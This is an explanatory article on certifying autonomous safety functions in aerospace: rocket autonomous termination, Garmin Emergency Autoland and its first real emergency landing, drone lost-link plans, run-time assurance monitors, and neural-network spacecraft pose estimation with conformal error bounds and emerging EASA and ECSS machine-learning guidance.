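In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, while independent reports suggested hundreds. The rocket carried a termination system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. With autonomous termination, people would have to make that choice in advance and write it into the rules. They would have time to discuss it and have others review it, but the software would apply the rules even in a situation they did not foresee.

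Range staff approve the system for each mission and still monitor its condition on a display during launch day. For crewed flights, NASA wants engineers to consider whether people should be able to command or override the software.

A person also still decides whether to launch. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the Florida range for the first autonomous Falcon 9 flight, described the launch as very tense and told O'Callaghan, "If there had been an anomaly, I was the one who approved it." Unless the rocket carries a radio command system, that approval is the range's last chance to stop a mistake in the rules from taking effect.

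## Aircraft that continue without a pilot or a control link

When something goes badly wrong on a rocket, a termination unit ends the flight. An aeroplane whose pilot has collapsed, or a drone that has lost its radio link, usually has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere safe to land, and it needs a reliable position estimate to get there.

### When the regulator is an outsider

NASA runs the Orion programme and also certifies the capsule, but a company that wants to sell an aeroplane needs approval from an outside regulator. This is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. The company and the regulator first agree which rules apply and what evidence would satisfy each one. The company then carries out the analyses and tests, and if the regulator accepts the results, it issues a type certificate for the design. Anyone who later makes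 a major change, such as adding a new autopilot, needs a supplemental type certificate.

The FAA authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to make checks on its behalf, so the separation is not complete, but a manufacturer cannot waive a rule for itself.

Aviation regulators start from the worst effect a failure could have. The table shows the usual targets for airliners and the matching software levels in DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

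| Worst effect | Highest acceptable rate | Software level | Objectives | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | A | 71 | Every condition shown to affect its decision (MC/DC) |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
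| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | No fixed number | D | 26 | No coverage target, but tests of the high-level requirements |
| None | None | E | 0 | None |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that each requirement traces to a test. Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but Level A requires someone other than the author to check 30 of them, and Level B only 18. These levels depend only on the effect of a failure, unlike NASA's software classes.

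Meeting a software level does not guarantee a particular failure rate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that software fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or 340,000 years. Engineers therefore calculate probabilities for hardware faults and rely on disciplined development to keep errors out of the software.

The FAA accepts a higher rate of catastrophic failures for small aeroplanes than for airliners, up to one per million flight hours for the lightest ones with a single piston engine. It reasons, in part, that airliner standards would make useful safety equipment too expensive for owners of small aeroplanes.

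### How Garmin's Autoland works

Garmin's Emergency Autoland can take over a small aeroplane, choose an airport and land there. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways it can start:

- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The aircraft flies erratically, the system steadies it, and the pilot does not respond to a check.
- The emergency descent mode brings the aircraft down, typically after a loss of cabin pressure, and the pilot does not respond.

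Some manufacturers also let the emergency system start automatically after a long period without pilot input. In *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA reports a delay of up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button, and two minutes after an automatic trigger, which lets the pilot cancel a false alarm. The pilot can also take back control at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

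The emergency flight then follows these steps, which Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, describes for EASA.

1. The system sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code 7700 and broadcasts a Mayday call. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic.
2. It picks an airport, usually within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), that has a published satellite-guided approach. It weighs the runway's length and width, the weather, the terrain and the fuel left.
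3. It broadcasts its position, destination, runway and expected landing time, and repeats the message on the emergency frequency. Near the airport it also uses the local frequency.
4. It flies to the start of the approach, avoiding known terrain and bad weather. If the weather at the airport becomes too bad, it chooses another.
5. It flies the approach, raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It then warns other pilots that the runway is blocked.

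Unlike a human pilot, the system does not check whether a runway is closed or has vehicles on it, and it cannot follow a controller's instructions. The FAA's overview, written for the first three models, adds that the system is not linked to the collision-avoidance equipment. IFATCA writes that the aircraft can follow that equipment's warnings, so this may have changed or may vary between models.

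Navigation is a weak point too. If the aircraft loses its GPS signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. This is sensible during a short outage, because relying on a wrong position near the ground could be fatal, but during a long one the aircraft could run out of fuel.

### What the FAA approved

The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600/SLS, a single-engined turboprop (AIN, 2020). The approval covered that aircraft with the system installed. Although Garmin developed the system, the aircraft's manufacturer had to bring it to the FAA, as AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland* explained shortly before the approval. The Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet followed the same year. For the TBM 940's European approval, test crews flew a complete emergency scenario with air traffic controllers, and the aircraft landed and shut down without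 help from the pilot.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had Garmin Autoland (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). The latest approvals include the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, which the FAA and EASA cleared in September (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

All of these approvals are for emergencies only. Some airliners land automatically in routine service, but the FAA treats that as a separate function, for which operators generally need approved pilot training and maintenance. According to O'Callaghan, Garmin said in 2020 that a routine version of Autoland would be much harder to certify.

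The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) explains how an applicant can get an emergency-only system approved. The applicant defines exactly what the system is for, lists the ways it could fail and classifies each failure by severity. Some rules for small aeroplanes assume a working pilot, so an automatic landing may not meet them. In that case, under the older rules, the applicant identifies compensating features and asks the FAA to find an "equivalent level of safety". The FAA decides case by case, and in March 2026 its general policy was still a draft.

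### Judged against a pilot who cannot fly

An emergency system can be worth having even if it is far too unreliable for routine use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone pilot becomes unable to fly once in a million flight hours, and that Autoland fails in one landing out of 50. That failure rate would be unacceptable for routine landings, but without Autoland, every flight with an incapacitated pilot would probably crash. Autoland would reduce the rate of these crashes to one in 50 million flight hours.

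If the system took control from a healthy pilot once in 10,000 hours, and the pilot could not regain it, the system would cause one crash in 500,000 hours, twice as many crashes as it was meant to prevent. The evidence that it stays off when it isn't needed, and that a pilot can always disconnect it, therefore has to be much stronger than the evidence that it lands well.

Unwanted activations happen. In September 2024, an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet on its approach to Austin, Texas. According to IFATCA, preliminary data indicate that the jet's emergency system then activated twice, for 10 seconds each time. The pilot landed safely.

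### The first emergency landing

Autoland completed its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there.

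The aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation", but both pilots were conscious. Their company said they had chosen to leave the system on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained pressure loss, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Pilots also cannot use only part of the emergency function. The FAA confirmed that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system had activated (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*).

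This was good evidence that the system works in real weather and traffic, although the crew could have corrected a mistake. EASA advises pilots not to use the system when they are fully capable of landing. The crew had good reasons for leaving it on, but if capable pilots come to rely on it, regulators will have to compare it with a capable pilot, which is a much higher standard for approval.

### When a drone loses its link

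The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft is on the ground and sends commands by radio. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a plan that the operator loaded before take-off. A typical plan has several stages:

1. Continue briefly on the current route, in case the link returns.
2. Fly to a chosen point and circle there while the equipment tries to reconnect.
3. Return to base, or fly to another landing site, along a pre-set route.
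4. Land automatically.
5. If none of this is possible, end the flight where it is least likely to hurt anyone.

The operator has to work out how long the drone can circle before it must fly home. Suppose it is 12 kilometres from base and flies at an airspeed of 20 metres per second into a headwind of 5 metres per second. It gets home in 12,000 / 15 = 800 seconds. If the battery will last 1,200 seconds and the operator wants 120 in reserve for landing, the drone can circle for at most 280 seconds. If the headwind rises to 10 metres per second, the trip takes 1,200 seconds, which would use the whole battery, so the drone needs a closer landing site.

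A drone that loses its control link can reliably fly home only if it can still determine its position. Radio jamming can block both the control link and GPS, so operators need a separate plan for losing both, such as landing at once or navigating by another sensor.

### Why controllers need to know what comes next

A controller cannot instruct an aircraft that has lost its link or its pilot, and can only move other aircraft out of its way. At 250 knots, an aircraft covers about 15 kilometres in two minutes. Other aircraft only have to avoid a narrow strip if the controller knows the aircraft's route, but they may have to stay out of a circle 30 kilometres across if it might turn in any direction.

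Pilots who lose their radio have a standard procedure to follow. According to IFATCA, automatic emergency systems have no international standard yet, so manufacturers have chosen different manoeuvres.

| System | When it acts | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Dassault Automatic Descent Mode | Cabin pressure falls above 30,000 feet with the autopilot on | Turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet |
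| Airbus Automatic Emergency Descent | The crew does not react within 15 seconds of a pressure warning | Holds its heading, or moves about 3 nautical miles right of its route, and descends |
| Garmin Autoland | A button, or an unresponsive pilot | Flies straight for 25 seconds, then heads for an airport it has chosen |

Controllers may not hear a broadcast on the emergency frequency, because in many places they do not have to monitor it, and some cannot. The FAA told its controllers in 2020 to treat an automatic broadcast as a declared emergency and to expect that their own calls might go unanswered (*Emergency Autoland System*).

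A European research project called SOLO is studying what should happen if the only pilot of an airliner collapses. In its trials, the aircraft flew a predictable segment for seven minutes if cruising, or three if already near its destination. One partner tested closing the runway to other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and another suggested 50. The controllers coped well, but IFATCA, the international air traffic controllers' federation, considers the simulations unrealistically "perfect" and doubts that they show how controllers would handle a surprise. The project's advisers have not settled who would be responsible for separating the aircraft from other traffic.

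### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, most commercial drones fly under Part 107, which generally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. The pilot must ensure that a drone poses no undue risk to people or other aircraft if it goes out of control, but Part 107 does not prescribe a manoeuvre for a lost link. Larger uncrewed aircraft that fly among other traffic can signal a lost link to controllers with a special transponder code, 7400.

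The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. The agency published the proposal in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under White House review on 3 December. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to these drones in some circumstances. It would then matter more that a drone without a pilot behaves predictably, because the crews of those aircraft could not count on it to move aside. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

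The EU's rules are more explicit about lost links. Its product regulation, 2019/945, sorts drones into seven classes, C0 to C6. Drones in several of these classes, though not in C0 or C4, must have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the risk to others. The manufacturer chooses the manoeuvre. For flights out of the pilot's sight, the operator usually needs permission from a national authority, based on a risk assessment that covers emergencies such as a lost link.

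### A simple monitor for a complex function

Some on-board software is too complicated to verify completely, such as a planner that finds its own route round obstacles. Run-time assurance lets a drone use it anyway, as long as something simpler can step in. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to build such a system from four main parts:

- **The complex function** flies the aircraft in normal conditions.
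- **The monitor** checks whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits.
- **The switch** takes control away from the complex function when the monitor detects a problem.
- **The backup** performs a simple, well-tested manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover.

Developers can then focus their strictest testing on the last three parts, which are small enough to check thoroughly. Mistakes by the complex function are acceptable if the monitor catches them while the backup can still act.

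For a drone flying towards a boundary it must not cross, the monitor has to switch while the remaining distance is still at least

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e,

where v is the speed, t is the time needed to detect the problem and switch, a is the braking deceleration and e is an allowance for position error. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to switch, braking of 4 metres per second squared and an allowance of 5 metres, the distance is 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. At 30 metres per second it is about 133 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A larger allowance is safer, but it makes the monitor interrupt more flights that were in no danger.

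The calculation depends on the position estimate. Suppose the drone's only satellite receiver has a fault that makes the boundary seem 80 metres farther away than it is. The monitor switches when the indicated distance is 65 metres, but by then the drone is already 15 metres past the boundary. It needs another 60 metres to stop, so it ends up 75 metres outside, even though the rest of the system worked as designed.

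The monitor could not catch the complex function's mistake because both would have used the same wrong position. A second satellite receiver would help if the first had broken, but a false signal could cause errors in both. A camera that matches the ground to a map, or a radio beacon, would be a more independent check. If the two positions differ by more than the allowance, the monitor can start the backup early without determining which is right.

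The backup must also work with the information still available after navigation fails. A return to base would fail for the same reason as the original flight. A parachute can slow the fall without knowing the aircraft's position, but the aircraft still needs a safe place to come down, so the operator has to make sure before take-off that the route offers one.

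## Navigation that uses neural networks

The complex function that a run-time monitor guards is increasingly likely to be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights. Programmers write the code around the weights, but a training program sets the weights by running thousands of example pictures through the network and adjusting them until the network's outputs are close to the known answers.

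Networks are useful for pictures that are hard to interpret with written rules. In navigation they have three main uses:

- **Detecting craters.** The network marks craters in a lander's pictures, and ordinary software matches them to a map to find the lander's position.
- **Estimating pose.** The network helps to find the position and orientation of another spacecraft, often a dead satellite that cannot send any data.
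- **Finding safe ground.** The network labels patches of ground as safe or hazardous, and the lander chooses a target.

Errors in identifying craters or estimating pose lead to a wrong position, but an error in identifying safe ground can put a lander on a boulder even if its position estimate is accurate.

### From a picture to a position

*Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) uses a common three-stage design to estimate the pose of Tango, a small satellite from the PRISMA mission.

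1. The software crops the picture around Tango, using the navigation filter's latest estimate or a separate detection network.
2. The main network produces 11 heatmaps, one for each of 11 known points on the satellite. The peak of each heatmap marks the most likely place for that point in the picture.
3. A geometric solver finds the position and orientation that best line up the known points with the marked ones.

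In the third stage, the solver looks for the rotation R and position **t** that satisfy

**y** = π(R**Y** + **t**)

as closely as possible for every point. **Y** is the point's place on the satellite, **y** is its place in the picture, and π describes how the camera projects a scene onto its detector.

Suppose two points on a satellite are 1 metre apart and equally far from the camera. If they appear 300 pixels apart in the image and the focal length is 3,000 pixels, the satellite is 3,000 × 1 / 300 = 10 metres away. If the network marks one point 3 pixels too far out, the calculated distance becomes 3,000 × 1 / 303, or about 9.9 metres.

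The width of each peak gives an error estimate, which the software can pass to the navigation filter with the measurement. But a narrow peak can be in the wrong place. Tango is nearly symmetrical, so a network can mark a mirror image of the correct points with narrow peaks, and the filter then receives a wrong pose with a small error estimate.

### Why the usual evidence is weaker

Engineers can inspect each step of OpNav's geometry. When OpNav overestimated the distance to Earth on Artemis I, they traced the error to one stored number, the 35 kilometres allowed for the atmosphere. A network trained on pictures with the same mistake would have no single number to correct. Engineers would have to make new pictures, retrain the network and repeat the tests, because retraining can change the output for any picture.

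Code coverage also reveals much less about a neural network than about conventional software. A network's code is mostly multiplication and addition in loops, with few decisions, so a handful of images can run every line, and perhaps achieve MC/DC, even if every weight is wrong.

Neural networks also leave a gap in traceability. Engineers can require a network to mark the corner of a solar panel to within 3 pixels, but no single line of code or weight implements that requirement. The training images partly serve as the specification. If none of them shows the panel in glare, the network's required behaviour in glare is effectively unspecified. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process.

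### Accurate on synthetic pictures, wrong on real ones

Labelled photographs from orbit are scarce, so developers usually train pose networks on computer-generated pictures. The public SPEED+ collection has 59,960 of these and 9,531 photographs of a Tango mock-up in a Stanford laboratory. The "lightbox" photographs use soft lighting to imitate sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the "sunlamp" photographs use a lamp to imitate direct sunlight.

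Park and D'Amico trained their networks only on the synthetic pictures, then tested them on other synthetic pictures, the two laboratory sets, and 25 photographs that PRISMA had taken in orbit. The table gives the average error in orientation.

| Training | Synthetic | Lightbox | Sunlamp | In orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic changes to the pictures | 0.64° | 6.49° | 13.18° | 36.45° |
| Random styles and textures added | 0.72° | 4.68° | 8.50° | 2.22° |
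| Final version, with higher resolution | 0.47° | 3.16° | 4.53° | 1.78° |

The first two rows show the same type of network, but the second was trained on much more heavily distorted pictures. This made it slightly worse on synthetic pictures and about 16 times better on the photographs from orbit, so a team with only synthetic test pictures would have chosen the wrong version. Twenty-five photographs are too few to establish a failure rate, but the improvement is far larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 5 degrees for the first version.

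### The best results in 2026

Accuracy has improved considerably since then. In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) adapted a general vision network with 840 million weights, again using only synthetic pictures of Tango. Their average orientation errors were 1.17 degrees on lightbox and 1.56 degrees on sunlamp, the lowest published figures they know of. The median position errors were 2.5 and 3.4 centimetres, at distances of 2.5 to 9.6 metres.

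The researchers cropped each photograph using Tango's true position, so these results exclude errors in finding the satellite. They also used the test photographs to choose some settings, which can make results look too good. To check for this, they chose the settings on half the photographs and tested on the other half. The errors were 1.22 and 1.52 degrees, so the choice of settings had little effect.

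The solver also seems to matter. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation*, trained a network to output the pose directly, and its error was about 12 degrees on both laboratory sets. They attribute most of the gap to the lack of a geometric stage, although the networks also differed in other ways.

A low average error can hide very large individual errors. Church and Nikolian's best system failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often by estimating a mirrored pose more than 30 degrees from the truth. Many of those 13 photographs were almost black or full of glare. At that failure rate, a spacecraft that took a picture every two seconds would get two or three gross errors in an hour-long approach.

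A navigation filter could reject a single mirrored pose, because it would look like a sudden, implausible turn. But glare can last for many pictures, and the filter has no history to compare with when it starts. Checking the distance would rarely help, since most of the mirrored poses had a plausible distance. The system combined three separately trained networks, but all three failed on one photograph in each laboratory set. Retraining the same design therefore does not give fully independent backups.

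Another approach is to continue training the network with real images. Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay (*DOPER*, 2026) did this with a mix of real and synthetic images, and report that their network adapted effectively to the lighting changes in SPEED+. A spacecraft could in principle continue the training in orbit, but that would change the network after its approval, and NASA might then require recertification for a crewed vehicle.

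### What each kind of evidence assumes

Developers can combine several kinds of evidence, each of which depends on a different assumption.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Defined operating conditions | Where the other evidence applies | The vehicle stays within them, or can tell when it has left |
| Data requirements | The pictures cover the listed conditions | The list includes everything that matters |
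| Held-out tests | The error rate on similar pictures | Pictures in flight resemble the test pictures |
| Detection of unfamiliar pictures | Some bad answers never reach the filter | Bad answers come with a visible warning sign |
| Conformal bounds | The true value lies inside a region at a stated rate | Calibration and flight pictures come from the same source |
| Proof over small changes | No change within a set limit moves the answer too far | Real changes stay within the limit, and the original answer was right |

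The operating conditions for a neural network have to cover more than those for map matching. Mars 2020's engineers set limits on sunlight and terrain. For a pose network, engineers would also need to specify the camera, the target satellite and the distance. Stanford's laboratory can only test distances up to about 10 metres, so its photographs provide little evidence of how a network would perform on an approach from 50 metres.

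A simple safeguard is to withhold answers with low confidence. In a simpler version of Church and Nikolian's system, the median confidence was above 0.9 for correct poses and below 0.4 for mirrored ones. Withholding the least confident 2 per cent of answers would have removed every mirrored pose. With a smaller network, removing them all would have meant withholding 10 per cent.

That is promising, but the researchers chose these cut-offs after seeing which answers were wrong. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) warns that a network's own confidence may be particularly misleading on real pictures. Discarding low-confidence answers can therefore be useful even if high confidence isn't a good reason to trust the rest.

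### An error bound with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a region that contains the true answer at a chosen rate. Chenni and colleagues applied it to Tango. With 999 calibration pictures and a target of 90 per cent, the method works like this:

1. Engineers run the network on 999 pictures with known answers that they did not use in training.
2. For each picture, they multiply the error at each of the 11 points by the network's confidence there, and keep the largest result as the score.
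3. They sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold, τ.
4. For a new picture, the software draws a circle around each marked point with a radius of τ/p, where p is the confidence.
5. The region consists of every pose that puts all 11 points inside their circles.

If τ is 2 pixels, a point with a confidence of 0.5 gets a radius of 4 pixels, and one with a confidence of 0.1 gets a radius of 20 pixels.

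The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the threshold. This holds for any network, but an inaccurate one produces very large circles.

Sometimes no pose fits all the circles, and the resulting empty region is a useful warning. A silent failure is more dangerous because the software produces a normal-looking region that does not contain the true pose.

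Chenni and colleagues first calibrated on synthetic pictures and tested on the laboratory photographs, which breaks the assumption. They then used an image-translation network to make the synthetic pictures look like the photographs. This left the satellite's position unchanged, so the known answers remained valid. The table shows the results for a target of 90 per cent.

| Calibration pictures | Test set | True pose in region | Empty region | Silent failure |
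|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Lightbox | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Synthetic | Sunlamp | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Translated | Lightbox | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Translated | Sunlamp | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

Translation made the bound far more reliable but less precise. The method also averages the poses in the region into a single estimate. The median position error of that estimate rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres on lightbox because the circles were larger.

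Translating the pictures did not restore the formal guarantee either. Chenni and colleagues show that coverage can fall short of the intended level by as much as the difference between the scores on translated and real pictures, and measuring that difference requires labelled real pictures. They also trained the translator on the test photographs, without the labels, which a mission could not do before reaching its destination.

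Oddly, at a target of 95 per cent, synthetic calibration succeeded, with about 97 per cent on both sets, while translated calibration fell slightly short, at 94.5 and 93.7 per cent. A team that checked only this setting could have concluded that synthetic calibration was adequate. Navigation often requires 99.7 per cent, which would be harder still to reach, because the network seems to perform so badly on a few photographs that their scores exceed every threshold the researchers tried.

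The guarantee is also an average over all pictures. If glare affects a tenth of them, a system could miss the true pose in every picture with glare and still meet a 90 per cent target. Those misses could come one after another during an approach.

Where the assumption holds, motion-planning software can use a calibrated bound as its safety margin for position error. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) describes an aircraft docking planner that does this. A run-time monitor could also use the bound as its allowance for position error.

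### Proofs about small changes

Engineers can also prove that small changes in a picture will not change a network's answer by more than a set amount. Take an invented network with two brightness inputs, a and b, and one output in pixels:

y = 10 × max(0, 2a − b).

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the output is 6. Suppose noise can change each input by up to 0.01. Then 2a − b lies between 0.57 and 0.63, so the output lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The proof covers every combination of noise within that limit.

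Large networks repeat this kind of step across many layers. Simple bounds widen at each layer until they are no longer useful, and exact calculations take too long. Researchers have proved docking properties for a small network, but a network with 840 million weights is much harder to analyse.

The proof also does not show that 6 was the right answer. If the network marked a mirror-image point, a proof of stability shows only that it will keep marking that point when the noise changes. A moving shadow could change *a* from 0.5 to 0.1, far outside the proven limit.

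### Rules that are still being written

European aviation has guidance and proposed rules for machine learning. EASA sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with people and can act under their oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. EASA's 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and leave reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, and hybrid and generative AI for later. A second proposal would apply them to each area of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned this second proposal for 2026, but the agency did not mention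 it in its September 2026 conference paper.

In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). Level 3 would probably matter most for a network that has to navigate after a pilot collapses. Companies can seek approval before the rules are final, because in 2023 EASA was already applying its earlier guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions.

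The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers only machine learning in aircraft systems and equipment, not spacecraft or other kinds of AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether they met the earlier date.

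European space projects have had guidance on machine learning since November 2024, when ECSS published its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). It covers the choice of data, training, testing and the use of a model inside a "safety cage", where other software limits the effect of a bad output. It focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Brauer (2021), in *Handbook*, explained that it was needed because the existing European software rules suited predictable control algorithms, and developers could not use them to verify AI for critical applications. ECSS's March 2025 document list also includes a machine-learning standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C (ECSS, 2025).

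### Advice or authority

The processors for these networks have reached orbit, but the pose results come from the ground. Church and Nikolian ran their network on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module, which took 134 milliseconds per pass and drew 32 watts. The most accurate version of the network needs 12 passes, or about 1.5 seconds, which is close to the limit for a filter that updates every two seconds. Modules from the same family flew in 2026 on Aethero's Phobos and EDGX's STERNA payloads, but Church and Nikolian have not tested their module under radiation.

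Park and D'Amico also processed PRISMA's photographs after the mission. Their network therefore did not control a spacecraft, and its good results do not show how a vehicle would behave after acting on a wrong pose estimate.

A cautious programme could use a network only to propose a position or a landing site, and use conventional software to accept or reject the proposal. A strong reason to do this is that networks can fail without warning. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. For example, software can project the satellite's known shape onto the picture and test whether the outlines match. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the check, as they would with a run-time monitor.

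But the check can cancel the network's advantage, because conventional image processing may fail in the same glare and shadow that made the network attractive. A mirrored pose of a nearly symmetrical satellite may also pass the check because its outline is almost right. A laser sensor would provide a more independent check, but Church and Nikolian cite one that weighs at least 12 kilograms and uses about 71 watts, more than twice as much as their computer. A strict check can also reject too many results. With one of Chenni and colleagues' settings, 72 per cent of the sunlamp pictures produced an empty region.

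The better choice depends on how often the vehicle will meet conditions the network was not trained for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network chooses a safe landing site 99 per cent of the time in familiar lighting and 70 per cent in unfamiliar lighting, while a conventional method succeeds 85 per cent of the time in both. A check switches the lander to the conventional method in every unfamiliar case and, by mistake, in a fifth of familiar ones.

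| | Familiar lighting | Unfamiliar lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99% | 70% |
| Network with a check | 96.2% | 85% |

The check prevents more landing crashes than it causes only if the chance of unfamiliar lighting is above about 16 per cent. A better check would lower this threshold, so developers need to measure both how often the check rejects good answers and how many bad ones it catches.

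A spacecraft in a rendezvous can usually back away and try again, so a false alarm wastes some time and propellant. A strict check is therefore much easier to justify during a rendezvous than in the last minute of a landing.
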